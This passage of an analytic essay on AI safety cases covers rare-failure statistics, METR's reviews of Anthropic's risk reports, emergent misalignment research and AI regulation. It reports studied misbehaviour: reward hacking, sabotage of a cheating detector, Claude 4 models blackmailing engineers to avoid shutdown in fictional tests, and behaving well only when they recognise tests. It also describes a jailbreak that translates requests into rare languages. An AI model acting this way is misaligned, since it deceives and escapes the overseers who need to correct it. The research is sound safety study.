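| 1 in 100 patients | 300 patients |
| 1 in 1,000 deployments (Clymer and colleagues' example for AI catastrophes) | 3,000 deployments |
| 1 in 10 million per year (Buhl and colleagues' sketch for a frontier model) | 30 million years |
| 1 in 1 billion per flight hour (the FAA's limit for a catastrophic failure condition) | 3 billion flight hours |

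A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need 1,000 years to complete 3 billion hours. Thirty years without a failure would prove little, because a system that fails ten times as often as the FAA allows would still have about a 40% chance of lasting that long without one. One year without an AI catastrophe proves even less, since by the exact formula it rules out only a yearly probability above 95%.

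Counting conversations instead of years does not shorten the time a developer would need. If a model has a billion conversations a year, a limit of 1 in 10 million per year becomes 1 in 10 million billion per conversation. The developer would need 30 million billion conversations without a catastrophe, which would again take 30 million years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, engineers would have to run it for about 1.1 million years to see one failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

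Prior knowledge helps only if it is very strong. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who starts with no opinion of a program and sees it run for a billion hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another billion without failing. To be as confident without testing for that long, someone needs good reasons to trust the program before testing begins.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve the problem either, because common faults tend to appear first. Later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. People who try to provoke dangerous answers from an AI model may likewise find the easy methods first and miss the obscure ones.

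Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could run enough tests in 16 days. An AI model that advises on rare emergencies could qualify only if its tests resembled real emergencies, and the model might behave differently if it recognised them as tests.

### What engineers use instead

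Regulators approve aircraft software without seeing billions of hours of operation. The certification guidance that Littlewood and Strigini examined has rules for developing and documenting software but sets no numerical limit on its errors, because the drafters found no method of estimating error rates that they trusted enough. *Design for validation* reports that Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an industrial standard outside aviation that recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, although its drafters recognise how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability that way.

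Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that standards for cars and aircraft determine how much checking a given risk requires. Developers of frontier AI can't yet rely on comparable standards, so they have to decide for themselves when they have done enough.

Engineers also avoid relying on a single program. Under British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, cited by Littlewood and Strigini, operators could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands. Engineers can test that figure with 30,000 simulated emergencies. If a separate barrier also fails once in 10,000 demands, and the two fail independently, they will fail together once in 100 million demands.

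The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote on every output. Each program runs once a second and makes an error once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, the chance that the vote fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To prove independence, engineers would have to run the enormous number of tests they were trying to avoid.

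Programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for everyone. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini find clear evidence that using several versions improves reliability somewhat, so the method is still worthwhile. AI developers also use several barriers, such as filters, monitors and limits on access, but a request in an unusual language might get past both a model's training and the second model that monitors it.

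A barrier also has to be switched on. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A safety case that relied on those filters would have been wrong about those conversations, even if the filters had performed well in tests.

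Fault analysis has been applied to AI, as in the work on insulin pumps and welfare software. It can show how a harm might happen, but AI developers have few figures to put into it. An engineer may know how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has a comparable figure for how often a new model will try to deceive its monitor.

The remaining kinds of evidence are capability limits and expert judgement. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from them (METR, 2026). Based partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic, it still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. Evaluators who run out of hard enough tests have to rely more on this kind of judgement.

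### How much doubt an argument can carry

Barrett and colleagues tried to measure confidence in part of the template for cyberattacks by Goemans and colleagues. The part they chose has seven components, and the argument needs all of them. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95

With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be only about 70%. A complete safety case has many more components. Barrett and colleagues caution that their calculation treats the components as independent, and that a developer might gain confidence by supporting one claim with several different arguments.

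Confidence in a claim is different from the risk stated in the claim. Suppose a developer argues that a model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 10 million, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of error alone then adds

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 1 in 20,000, which is 500 times the limit. To bring that contribution down to 1 in 10 million, the reviewers would need to be 99.99% confident in the argument.

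It is also unclear where such confidence figures should come from. Barrett and colleagues used language models to simulate a panel of experts estimating probabilities. Others can repeat this more easily than they can reconvene a human panel, but a repeatable estimate can still be wrong. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to establish and saw much of its value in the process of estimating it, which can show a developer which doubts to work on first. They also recommend that outsiders look for flaws in the safety case.

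The same arithmetic applies to claims about everyday harm. A hospital arguing that its assistant treats men and women equally well also needs to defend every step of its argument. But it can measure wrong advice directly, so it usually needs fewer steps than a developer who has to infer the risk of a cyberattack from practice tasks.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, where a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, as very low. In August it rated the risk as low. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the company has considered enough of the ways a catastrophe could happen.

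Anthropic also claims that unnoticed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". It supports this with experience of earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of the actual training, and an assessment of the models' behaviour. From each of these alone, it concludes that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they don't share a weakness. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could make more than one of these kinds of evidence misleading. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

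Experience with earlier models is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses. Someone with no other information should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, the chance that the next one is safe would be 11 in 12. Even this estimate assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it is much more capable.

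Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument in an October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing.

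The review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion much more than Anthropic's argument for it. Because the review relies mainly on the model's limited capabilities, it gives little reassurance about later models.

METR had reached a similar verdict in May on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could cause a catastrophe by automating research. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release (METR, 2026). It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone, which relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

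In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supported a low estimate of catastrophic risk, this time for the models of mid-July. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Outsiders can't fully check these judgements. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too imprecise to verify and that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish much more evidence, instead of mainly checking the claims in a safety case.

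### Different evidence in the same safety case

These differences in evidence don't show that everyday and catastrophic harms need separate safety cases. British nuclear operators already cover both in one safety case, using measured radiation doses to support claims about normal operation and fault analysis to support claims about severe accidents.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because nuclear engineers can use counts in both parts. They know roughly how often pumps stop and valves stick, and can combine these figures into an estimate for the whole plant. Littlewood and Strigini report that this method has worked well for mechanical and electronic systems but has serious limits for design faults in software. AI developers can count some relevant failures, such as how many staged attacks a monitor misses, but they have no accepted way to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from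 those counts.

A combined AI safety case could therefore mislead its readers. A hospital board that has just read that 7,700 answers were checked may assume the claim about weapons has equally strong support. The developer should state beside each claim whether it depends on counts, capability tests or judgement. The developer would need to do this even in separate documents, because the board would still use both to decide whether to approve the assistant.

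Dividing safety cases by type of evidence would also group harms oddly. Hospitals can count fatal misdiagnoses, so these severe harms could be placed in the same category as biased hiring decisions. Mild distress is common but may be much harder for a company to count, and could therefore be grouped with loss of control.

Timing is a better reason to separate some of the work. A hospital can count errors in a small trial, but a developer may need its argument about catastrophe before anyone, including its own staff, uses the model. One safety case can cover both kinds of harm if its claims have different deadlines, though the developer may find it easier to finish the argument about catastrophe separately.

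### Testing the reviewers and the methods

Researchers could test whether combined safety cases mislead people. For one system, they could plant a gap in the error-rate data and a flaw in the argument about misuse, then give some reviewers a combined case and others two separate ones. If reviewers of the combined case missed more of the planted problems, even when every claim was labeled with its type of evidence, that would be a good reason to separate the cases.

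Developers could also publish forecasts of events they can count within months, such as how many staged attacks a monitor will miss. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case with confidence in a weather forecaster, whom people can judge by past forecasts. If events that a developer called 95% likely happened only 70% of the time, reviewers would know to discount its other claims. But accurate forecasts of common events wouldn't prove that the developer could judge one-in-10-million risks.

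Because METR doubts whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, those methods need a more direct test. Researchers could train models with hidden harmful aims, mix them with ordinary models, and ask assessors who don't know which is which to apply the risk report's methods. If the assessors identified all 30 of 30 harmful models without also rejecting most of the ordinary ones, the rule of three would put their miss rate below about 10% for models of that kind. A more capable model that developed a harmful aim during ordinary training might be harder to catch.

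## Whether small harms and catastrophes have the same causes

If catastrophes had the same causes as everyday harms, developers could study the rare events through the frequent ones, use the same evidence for both in a safety case, and lower the risk of disaster by reducing flattery or bias. Harding and Kirk-Giannini rely partly on this kind of continuity when they put bias and catastrophe in one field. But if the causes differ, a developer with an excellent everyday record may know nothing about the harms that could kill thousands, and may feel safer than it should.

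Even when small failures and catastrophes share some causes, a bad everyday record is more informative than a good one. Suppose that 10 of 100 AI models would cause a disaster in some circumstances. In 4 of those 10, the same flaw also causes frequent small failures. Another 9 of the 90 harmless models have frequent small failures for unrelated reasons. Of the 13 models with a bad record, 4 are dangerous, or 31%, which is about triple the original risk of 10%. Of the 87 with a good record, 6 are dangerous, or 7%, which is only slightly below the original risk. So a developer could have good reason to investigate small failures and still be wrong to cite their absence as evidence that no catastrophe will happen.

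### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers usually draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich thought that the same unsafe acts and conditions caused all three kinds of accident, so a factory that prevented small accidents would prevent serious ones too.

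The safety consultant Fred Manuele later tried to check the ratio and reported that Heinrich's original records were unavailable. Manuele also argued that companies can greatly reduce minor injuries without a matching fall in deaths. An invented refinery shows how. Each year it has 400 slips and cuts, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing one person, and four gas leaks, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an explosion that kills 15. The expected toll is

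400 × 1/20,000 + 4 × 15/1,000 = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08 deaths a year

Halving the slips and cuts would reduce the number of incidents by almost half, but expected deaths by only an eighth. Halving the gas leaks would barely change the number of incidents, but would reduce expected deaths by three times as much.

The evidence from real accidents is mixed. In 2004, Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf compared the causes of British railway incidents and found that only 3 of 21 types of cause differed significantly in frequency between injuries, damage and near misses. That supports Heinrich's view, at least within one industry. But in 2000, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that major US airlines with more non-fatal incidents tended to have a lower risk of passenger deaths.

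### Texas City

In March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 170. At the urging of the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, BP set up an independent panel led by former Secretary of State James Baker. *Impact of BP Baker Report* (Rodriguez et al., 2011) explains that the panel examined process safety, meaning the safety of the chemical processing, as distinct from how safely individual workers behave.

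The panel accepted that BP had greatly improved personal safety. But it said BP had mistaken its better injury rates for "an indication of acceptable process safety performance", as Izundu quotes in the *Oil & Gas Journal*. The panel found "material deficiencies" in the safety of all five of BP's American refineries. BP's history shows that managers can work hard on personal safety, succeed, and wrongly take that success as evidence of process safety, though one company's history can't show how often the two diverge.

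After Texas City, the oil industry kept counting small events but chose different ones. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with a new triangle. Serious releases of hazardous material are at the top, followed by smaller releases, then occasions when a safety device had to act, and finally lapses such as overdue inspections. Unlike a sprained ankle, these events can lead to an explosion. An AI developer could similarly count the times a model tried to get around one barrier and a second barrier stopped it. That count would probably be more useful than the number of rude answers the model gives to customers.

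### Why offshore safety cases cover only major accidents

British offshore safety cases already separate catastrophic accidents from everyday harms. After fire and explosions killed 167 people on the Piper Alpha oil platform, Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every operator submit a safety case. Each safety case would have to show that the operator had identified and controlled the installation's major hazards, and that people could shelter and escape in an emergency. The government made this a legal requirement in 1992. Operators of onshore chemical plants already had to write similar reports about major accidents before Cullen made his recommendation.

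Under the current regulations, from 2015, a major accident is any of the following:

- a fire, explosion, loss of well control or release of a dangerous substance that kills or seriously injures someone, or has significant potential to do so;
- major structural damage or loss of stability with the same actual or potential effect;
- the failure of divers' life support, the detachment of a diving bell, or the trapping of a diver in one;
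- any other event arising from work that kills or seriously injures five or more people;
- a major environmental incident that results from one of these events, apart from the diving accidents.

This definition therefore excludes a worker's fatal fall from a ladder but includes a gas leak that could have killed one person. For most of the list, the type of event matters more than the number of victims. The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act still cover falls from ladders, so the operator can't ignore them.

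People who want AI safety cases to cover only catastrophes could cite this as a precedent, and it is a better one than the nuclear principles. But an AI safety case that followed it would cover every attempt by a model to disable its monitoring, even attempts that failed and harmed nobody, which may be more than they want. It would also depend on someone else having a legal duty to deal with the everyday harms.

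### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

The best evidence for common causes in AI comes from fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a small set of examples. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then told users to electrocute themselves, for instance, and called for the eradication of humanity. It gave misaligned answers to a set of eight open questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

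Insecure code alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Giordani (2025) notes in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that it disappeared when the researchers trained the model on secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. The model apparently learned something more general from examples in which an assistant harms a user who trusts it.

Most follow-up studies report a single rate of misaligned answers, which doesn't reveal whether everyday and catastrophic harms rise together. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. They fine-tuned eight downloadable models on each of 13 narrow datasets, such as insecure code or wrong advice about cars, and excluded test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

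Δ = (*r*₂ − *r*₁) / (1 − *r*₁)

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of answers that showed the behaviour before and after fine-tuning. If discriminatory answers rose from 20% to 60%, Δ would be 0.5, or half of the worst possible deterioration. Three of the eight behaviours matter most here:

| Model | Discrimination | Hostility to humans or their oversight | Chemical, biological or nuclear risk |
|---|---|---|---|
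| Ministral-3-14B | 0.698 | 0.462 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.333 | 0.354 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.245 | 0.235 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.207 | 0.241 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.170 | 0.244 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Models that became more discriminatory also tended to become more hostile to oversight and to give more dangerous answers to questions about weapons, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 in both cases. Some of this correlation probably reflects how much the fine-tuning changed each model overall, which makes it weaker evidence for a common cause than it appears. The fine-tuning had almost no effect on Qwen3.8-27B, for example, perhaps because of that model's unusual architecture.

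The weapons figures are also much smaller than the others. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning on bad advice can increase a model's tendency to do harm but doesn't add to its knowledge of chemistry. If so, a developer needs separate evidence about the model's knowledge, regardless of how it behaves.

A reviewer also cannot infer the level of a particular harm from an overall score. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical scores on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on those questions, but their measured discrimination had risen by 0.18.

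It is unclear whether the problem grows as models improve. Owain Evans, who helped discover emergent misalignment, told Qureshi (2026) that stronger models are more vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between vulnerability and model size, but size is only a rough guide to strength, and they fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset.

### How far the misbehaviour spreads

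Researchers disagree about what these models have learned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work in which models with different narrow training converged on a shared internal representation of misalignment. Such a representation would be a fairly literal common cause, and developers could look for it directly.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, doubt that there is one such representation. A language model turns each prompt into a long list of numbers, so they could measure, before any fine-tuning, how far 822 prompts lay from the fine-tuning examples. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts farther from the examples received less harmful answers after fine-tuning (average rank correlation −0.73). The original models showed almost no such pattern (−0.07).

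They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. In one model, training on bad medical advice and on bad financial advice produced similar directions (0.77), but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse. A language model graded how harmful the answers were and agreed only moderately with human graders, so the exact figures based on its grades are uncertain.

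If Li and colleagues are right, a small failure mainly suggests that the model may fail in similar situations. A developer that found its model giving careless medical advice should check the model's financial advice next, and would have less reason to expect trouble when the model writes code.

### Cheating on training tasks

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately, but Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a fault that can arise in ordinary training. Developers use reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model may learn to pass the tests on a coding task without solving the problem, for example by making its code exit before the tests can fail. This wastes a programmer's time but is not a disaster.

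The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those methods worked. Once the model learned to cheat, its behaviour worsened on all their tests of misalignment. When they asked it to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. The same training thus led to both cheating, a mild fault, and sabotage, a much more worrying one, although the documents had made the cheating more likely.

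Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it kept misbehaving when it worked on tasks with software tools. A developer who relied on the chat record in a safety case would have made the same mistake as BP. When the model was told during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. So the amount of cheating doesn't determine the amount of sabotage, and a developer would need to know what the model had learned from being rewarded for cheating.

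### Good behaviour can spread too

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether rewarding good behavior in one area improves a model's behavior in others. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations about health, and rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The model did better than one with the usual training on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by an average of 11.3 percentage points. On impossible coding tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%.

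This gives hope that work on everyday conduct will help prevent worse harms. But the same researchers found that scores on different alignment tests were only weakly related across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5, with an average rank correlation of 0.107. If one model flatters users less than another, a reviewer can infer very little from that about which is more likely to scheme.

These findings are compatible because one kind of training may reduce many harms at once even though a low rate of one harm is poor evidence about the others. The OpenAI results therefore support working on everyday and severe harms together much more than they support using evidence about one as evidence about the other in a safety case.

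### Training that fixes only the test

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They mainly blame gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. The good behaviour it taught didn't carry over to situations where the model could act through software tools.

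Training on scenarios similar to the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate audits. About 10,000 examples in which the model did nothing wrong reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these reduced it to about 1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

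Training on more ordinary conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice, worked better. It matched the improvement on the blackmail test with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

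So the study gives some support to both sides. Good conduct in an everyday task carried over to a more serious one, but a good score on the serious test was misleading when the developer had trained the model for it. The scenarios were fictional and most of the experiments used older models. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their audits can't rule out catastrophic behaviour in other situations.

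Targeted training doesn't always fail in this way. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems work on ten problems one at a time, including deception and flattery, and develop remedies for each. The best remedies also worked in longer conversations, on larger models and on a benchmark that the systems hadn't used. But a remedy for flattery that works in new conversations may do nothing about sabotage.

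In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about Anthropic's overall experience. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a research team head's judgement, not an experimental result, but he has seen much more of the company's training than outsiders can. He also reports that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to discover why a model misbehaved.

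### Harms with and without a common cause

"Everyday harm" and "catastrophe" are too broad for a general answer. A developer has to trace particular failures:

| Everyday harm | Severe harm | Possible common cause |
|---|---|---|
| A model flatters users or cheats on coding tasks | A model deceives the people who monitor it | Training that rewards the appearance of success |
| A model serves speakers of less common languages badly | Someone gets weapons advice by translating a request into one of those languages | Too little training in those languages |
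| A hiring tool repeats an employer's past bias against women | Someone deliberately uses a model to build a weapon | None that is obvious |

Some evidence supports the second row. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. By trying several of these languages, they got GPT-4 to give harmful answers to 79% of the requests. Better data in those languages could make a model both fairer and harder to misuse.

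In the third row, the hiring tool is biased because it learned from biased decisions. The weapon requires a malicious person, a model with the relevant knowledge, and safeguards that fail. Correcting the hiring records would remove none of these conditions, and a perfectly fair model could still help a terrorist.

But the same kind of harm can have different causes. Domingues and colleagues made models more discriminatory by fine-tuning them on unrelated bad advice, which also made most of them more hostile to human oversight. A developer that finds discrimination therefore has to find the cause before deciding whether it is a warning of something worse. If the cause is old hiring data, the finding belongs with the evidence on fairness, but if the discrimination appeared after a change in the model's general training, the developer should also tell the team working on loss of control.

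Poor management can cause both small harms and catastrophes. Managers who rush a release or ignore testers could miss a biased hiring tool as well as a dangerous capability. Such habits are worth recording in any safety case, although BP's managers reduced everyday injuries while neglecting the risk of a major accident. Small harms can also add up to a catastrophe without sharing a cause with a sudden disaster.

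### What would settle the question

The most direct test would be to remove an everyday harm and see what else changes. Researchers could train several copies of a model to stop discriminating between job applicants, train other copies for equally long on neutral material, and then test all of them for sabotage, deception and help with weapons. If the first group did better on these tests, and also in audits that the researchers hadn't trained for, that would suggest that reducing bias also reduces catastrophic risk somewhat. Experiments so far have mostly made models worse or trained many good traits together, so they can't isolate the effect of reducing bias.

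Reusing evidence would require a different study. Developers could publish everyday and severe test scores for the same models, and researchers could check whether the everyday scores predict the severe ones among equally capable models. At the usual 95% confidence and 80% power, about 30 independent models would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a correlation of 0.107 would take almost 700 models, and a relationship that weak would be of little use to a reviewer.

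Real incidents could provide a check on both. Investigators could classify the causes of small AI failures, near misses and serious incidents without knowing how each one ended, as Wright and van der Schaaf did for the railways. They would need full records from developers, including the attempts that a safeguard stopped. If small failures and serious incidents had largely the same causes, developers could use the small failures as warnings. If serious incidents mostly had different causes, developers would need to find other warning signs, comparable to small gas leaks.

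## What laws, government institutes and companies count as safety

Lawmakers and AI companies have already decided which harms a developer must look for, which it must report, and which can stop a release, though researchers don't yet know whether small harms and catastrophes share causes. Most of them deal with catastrophes and discrimination under separate rules, but the European Union covers several kinds of harm under the same rules for some products.

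### One process for injury and discrimination

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has one set of rules for AI products and another for the general-purpose models inside them. Suppliers of products that the Act classes as "high-risk" have to run a risk management process that covers health, safety and fundamental rights. These products include software that sorts job applicants and software that triages emergency patients. Non-discrimination is a fundamental right in EU law, so the maker of a hiring tool has to look for bias through the same process that the maker of a surgical robot uses to look for injuries. A company selling a triage assistant would have to consider missed emergencies and unequal treatment in the same process.

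This is fairly close to what Habli and colleagues want, which is a single argument covering several kinds of harm. But the Act names safety and fundamental rights separately, so it is a precedent for covering discrimination and injury in one process, not for calling discrimination a safety problem.

Suppliers don't have to follow these rules yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The rules for hiring and triage software now start in December 2027, and those for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate start in August 2028.

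### How discrimination moved down the EU's list

Developers of general-purpose models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act's definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), has two main parts. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. (Fearnley and colleagues' "systemic harm" is a different idea, about unjust social structures.)

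The European Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice, which developers can sign as one way of showing that they comply. Large-scale discrimination began as a main risk and ended as an example:

| Version | Date | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | November 2024 | One of six systemic risks |
| Second draft | December 2024 | One of five risks that every developer must assess |
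| Third draft | March 2025 | On a list of optional risks |
| Final code | July 2025 | Among the examples a developer must consider when it looks for further risks |

The first draft's six risks also included weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control (DLA Piper, *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*). The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, already thought that draft paid too little attention to documented harms to rights and too much to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" (CDT, 2024). The second draft gave the example of many companies building products on one model and passing on its illegal bias. It excluded deliberate misuse, so an employer instructing a model to reject women would not have counted.

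CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) explains the change in March. The drafters decided to require assessment only of risks that arise from the most advanced capabilities, and thought other laws dealt better with the rest.

Amazon's experience with an experimental hiring tool supports the first reason. The company abandoned the tool, which marked down women's CVs, years before ChatGPT existed, so this kind of bias clearly doesn't require an advanced model. CDT replies with research on African American English, in which larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. That is evidence that some bias grows with capability, which is a weaker claim than saying it is specific to the most capable models. The final code also distinguishes between the two. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*,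 being specific to advanced capabilities is an essential characteristic of a systemic risk, while growing with capability is only a contributing one.

CDT has a better argument from the Act itself. One of the Act's recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose) gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks legislators had in mind. The drafters' reading fits the definition but is hard to reconcile with that recital.

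The change mattered because the third draft required developers to define an unacceptable level for each risk on the main list, and to have a way of deciding against release if their safeguards weren't good enough. They had no such duty for optional risks. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), added that outside assessors would look only at the risks a developer had chosen to identify.

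The final code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last of these touches on discrimination, because it includes exploiting people on the basis of protected characteristics. Otherwise, a developer must consider non-discrimination when it lists possible risks, and may treat discriminatory bias as a source of risk. It can then decide that the risk isn't systemic because less advanced models are biased too, and stop there.

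### Whether other EU laws fill the gap

The drafters' second reason was that the AI Act's product rules, data protection law and the EU's laws on digital platforms would cover discrimination. CDT disputes this. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to products, not models, and many products built on a powerful model aren't high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk products only have to manage risks they can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information. CDT argues that redesigning a product won't remove bias that comes from someone else's model. Under the Digital Services Act, only platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess risks to rights.

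I think CDT overstates the point about design. A company that builds a hiring tool can choose a different model, hide applicants' names, or compare shortlisting rates before it sells the tool. But it needs to know what to look for. CDT found that the third draft required model developers to share very little by default about their training data or the biases they had detected. The company would be responsible for a fault that the model's developer was better placed to find.

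The division of work also depends on the product rules being in force. In December 2026 they are not, so the code relies on protections against biased hiring tools that are a year away. Until then, a rejected applicant who suspects bias can use ordinary discrimination law.

There is a practical case for a short list. The experts who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. Most hiring tools come from other companies, so even if the code had a strict rule on discrimination, it would have affected those tools only through the models they use.

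### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which governs developers of frontier models, does not cover discrimination. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's focus on catastrophic risk with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns".

The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

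- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

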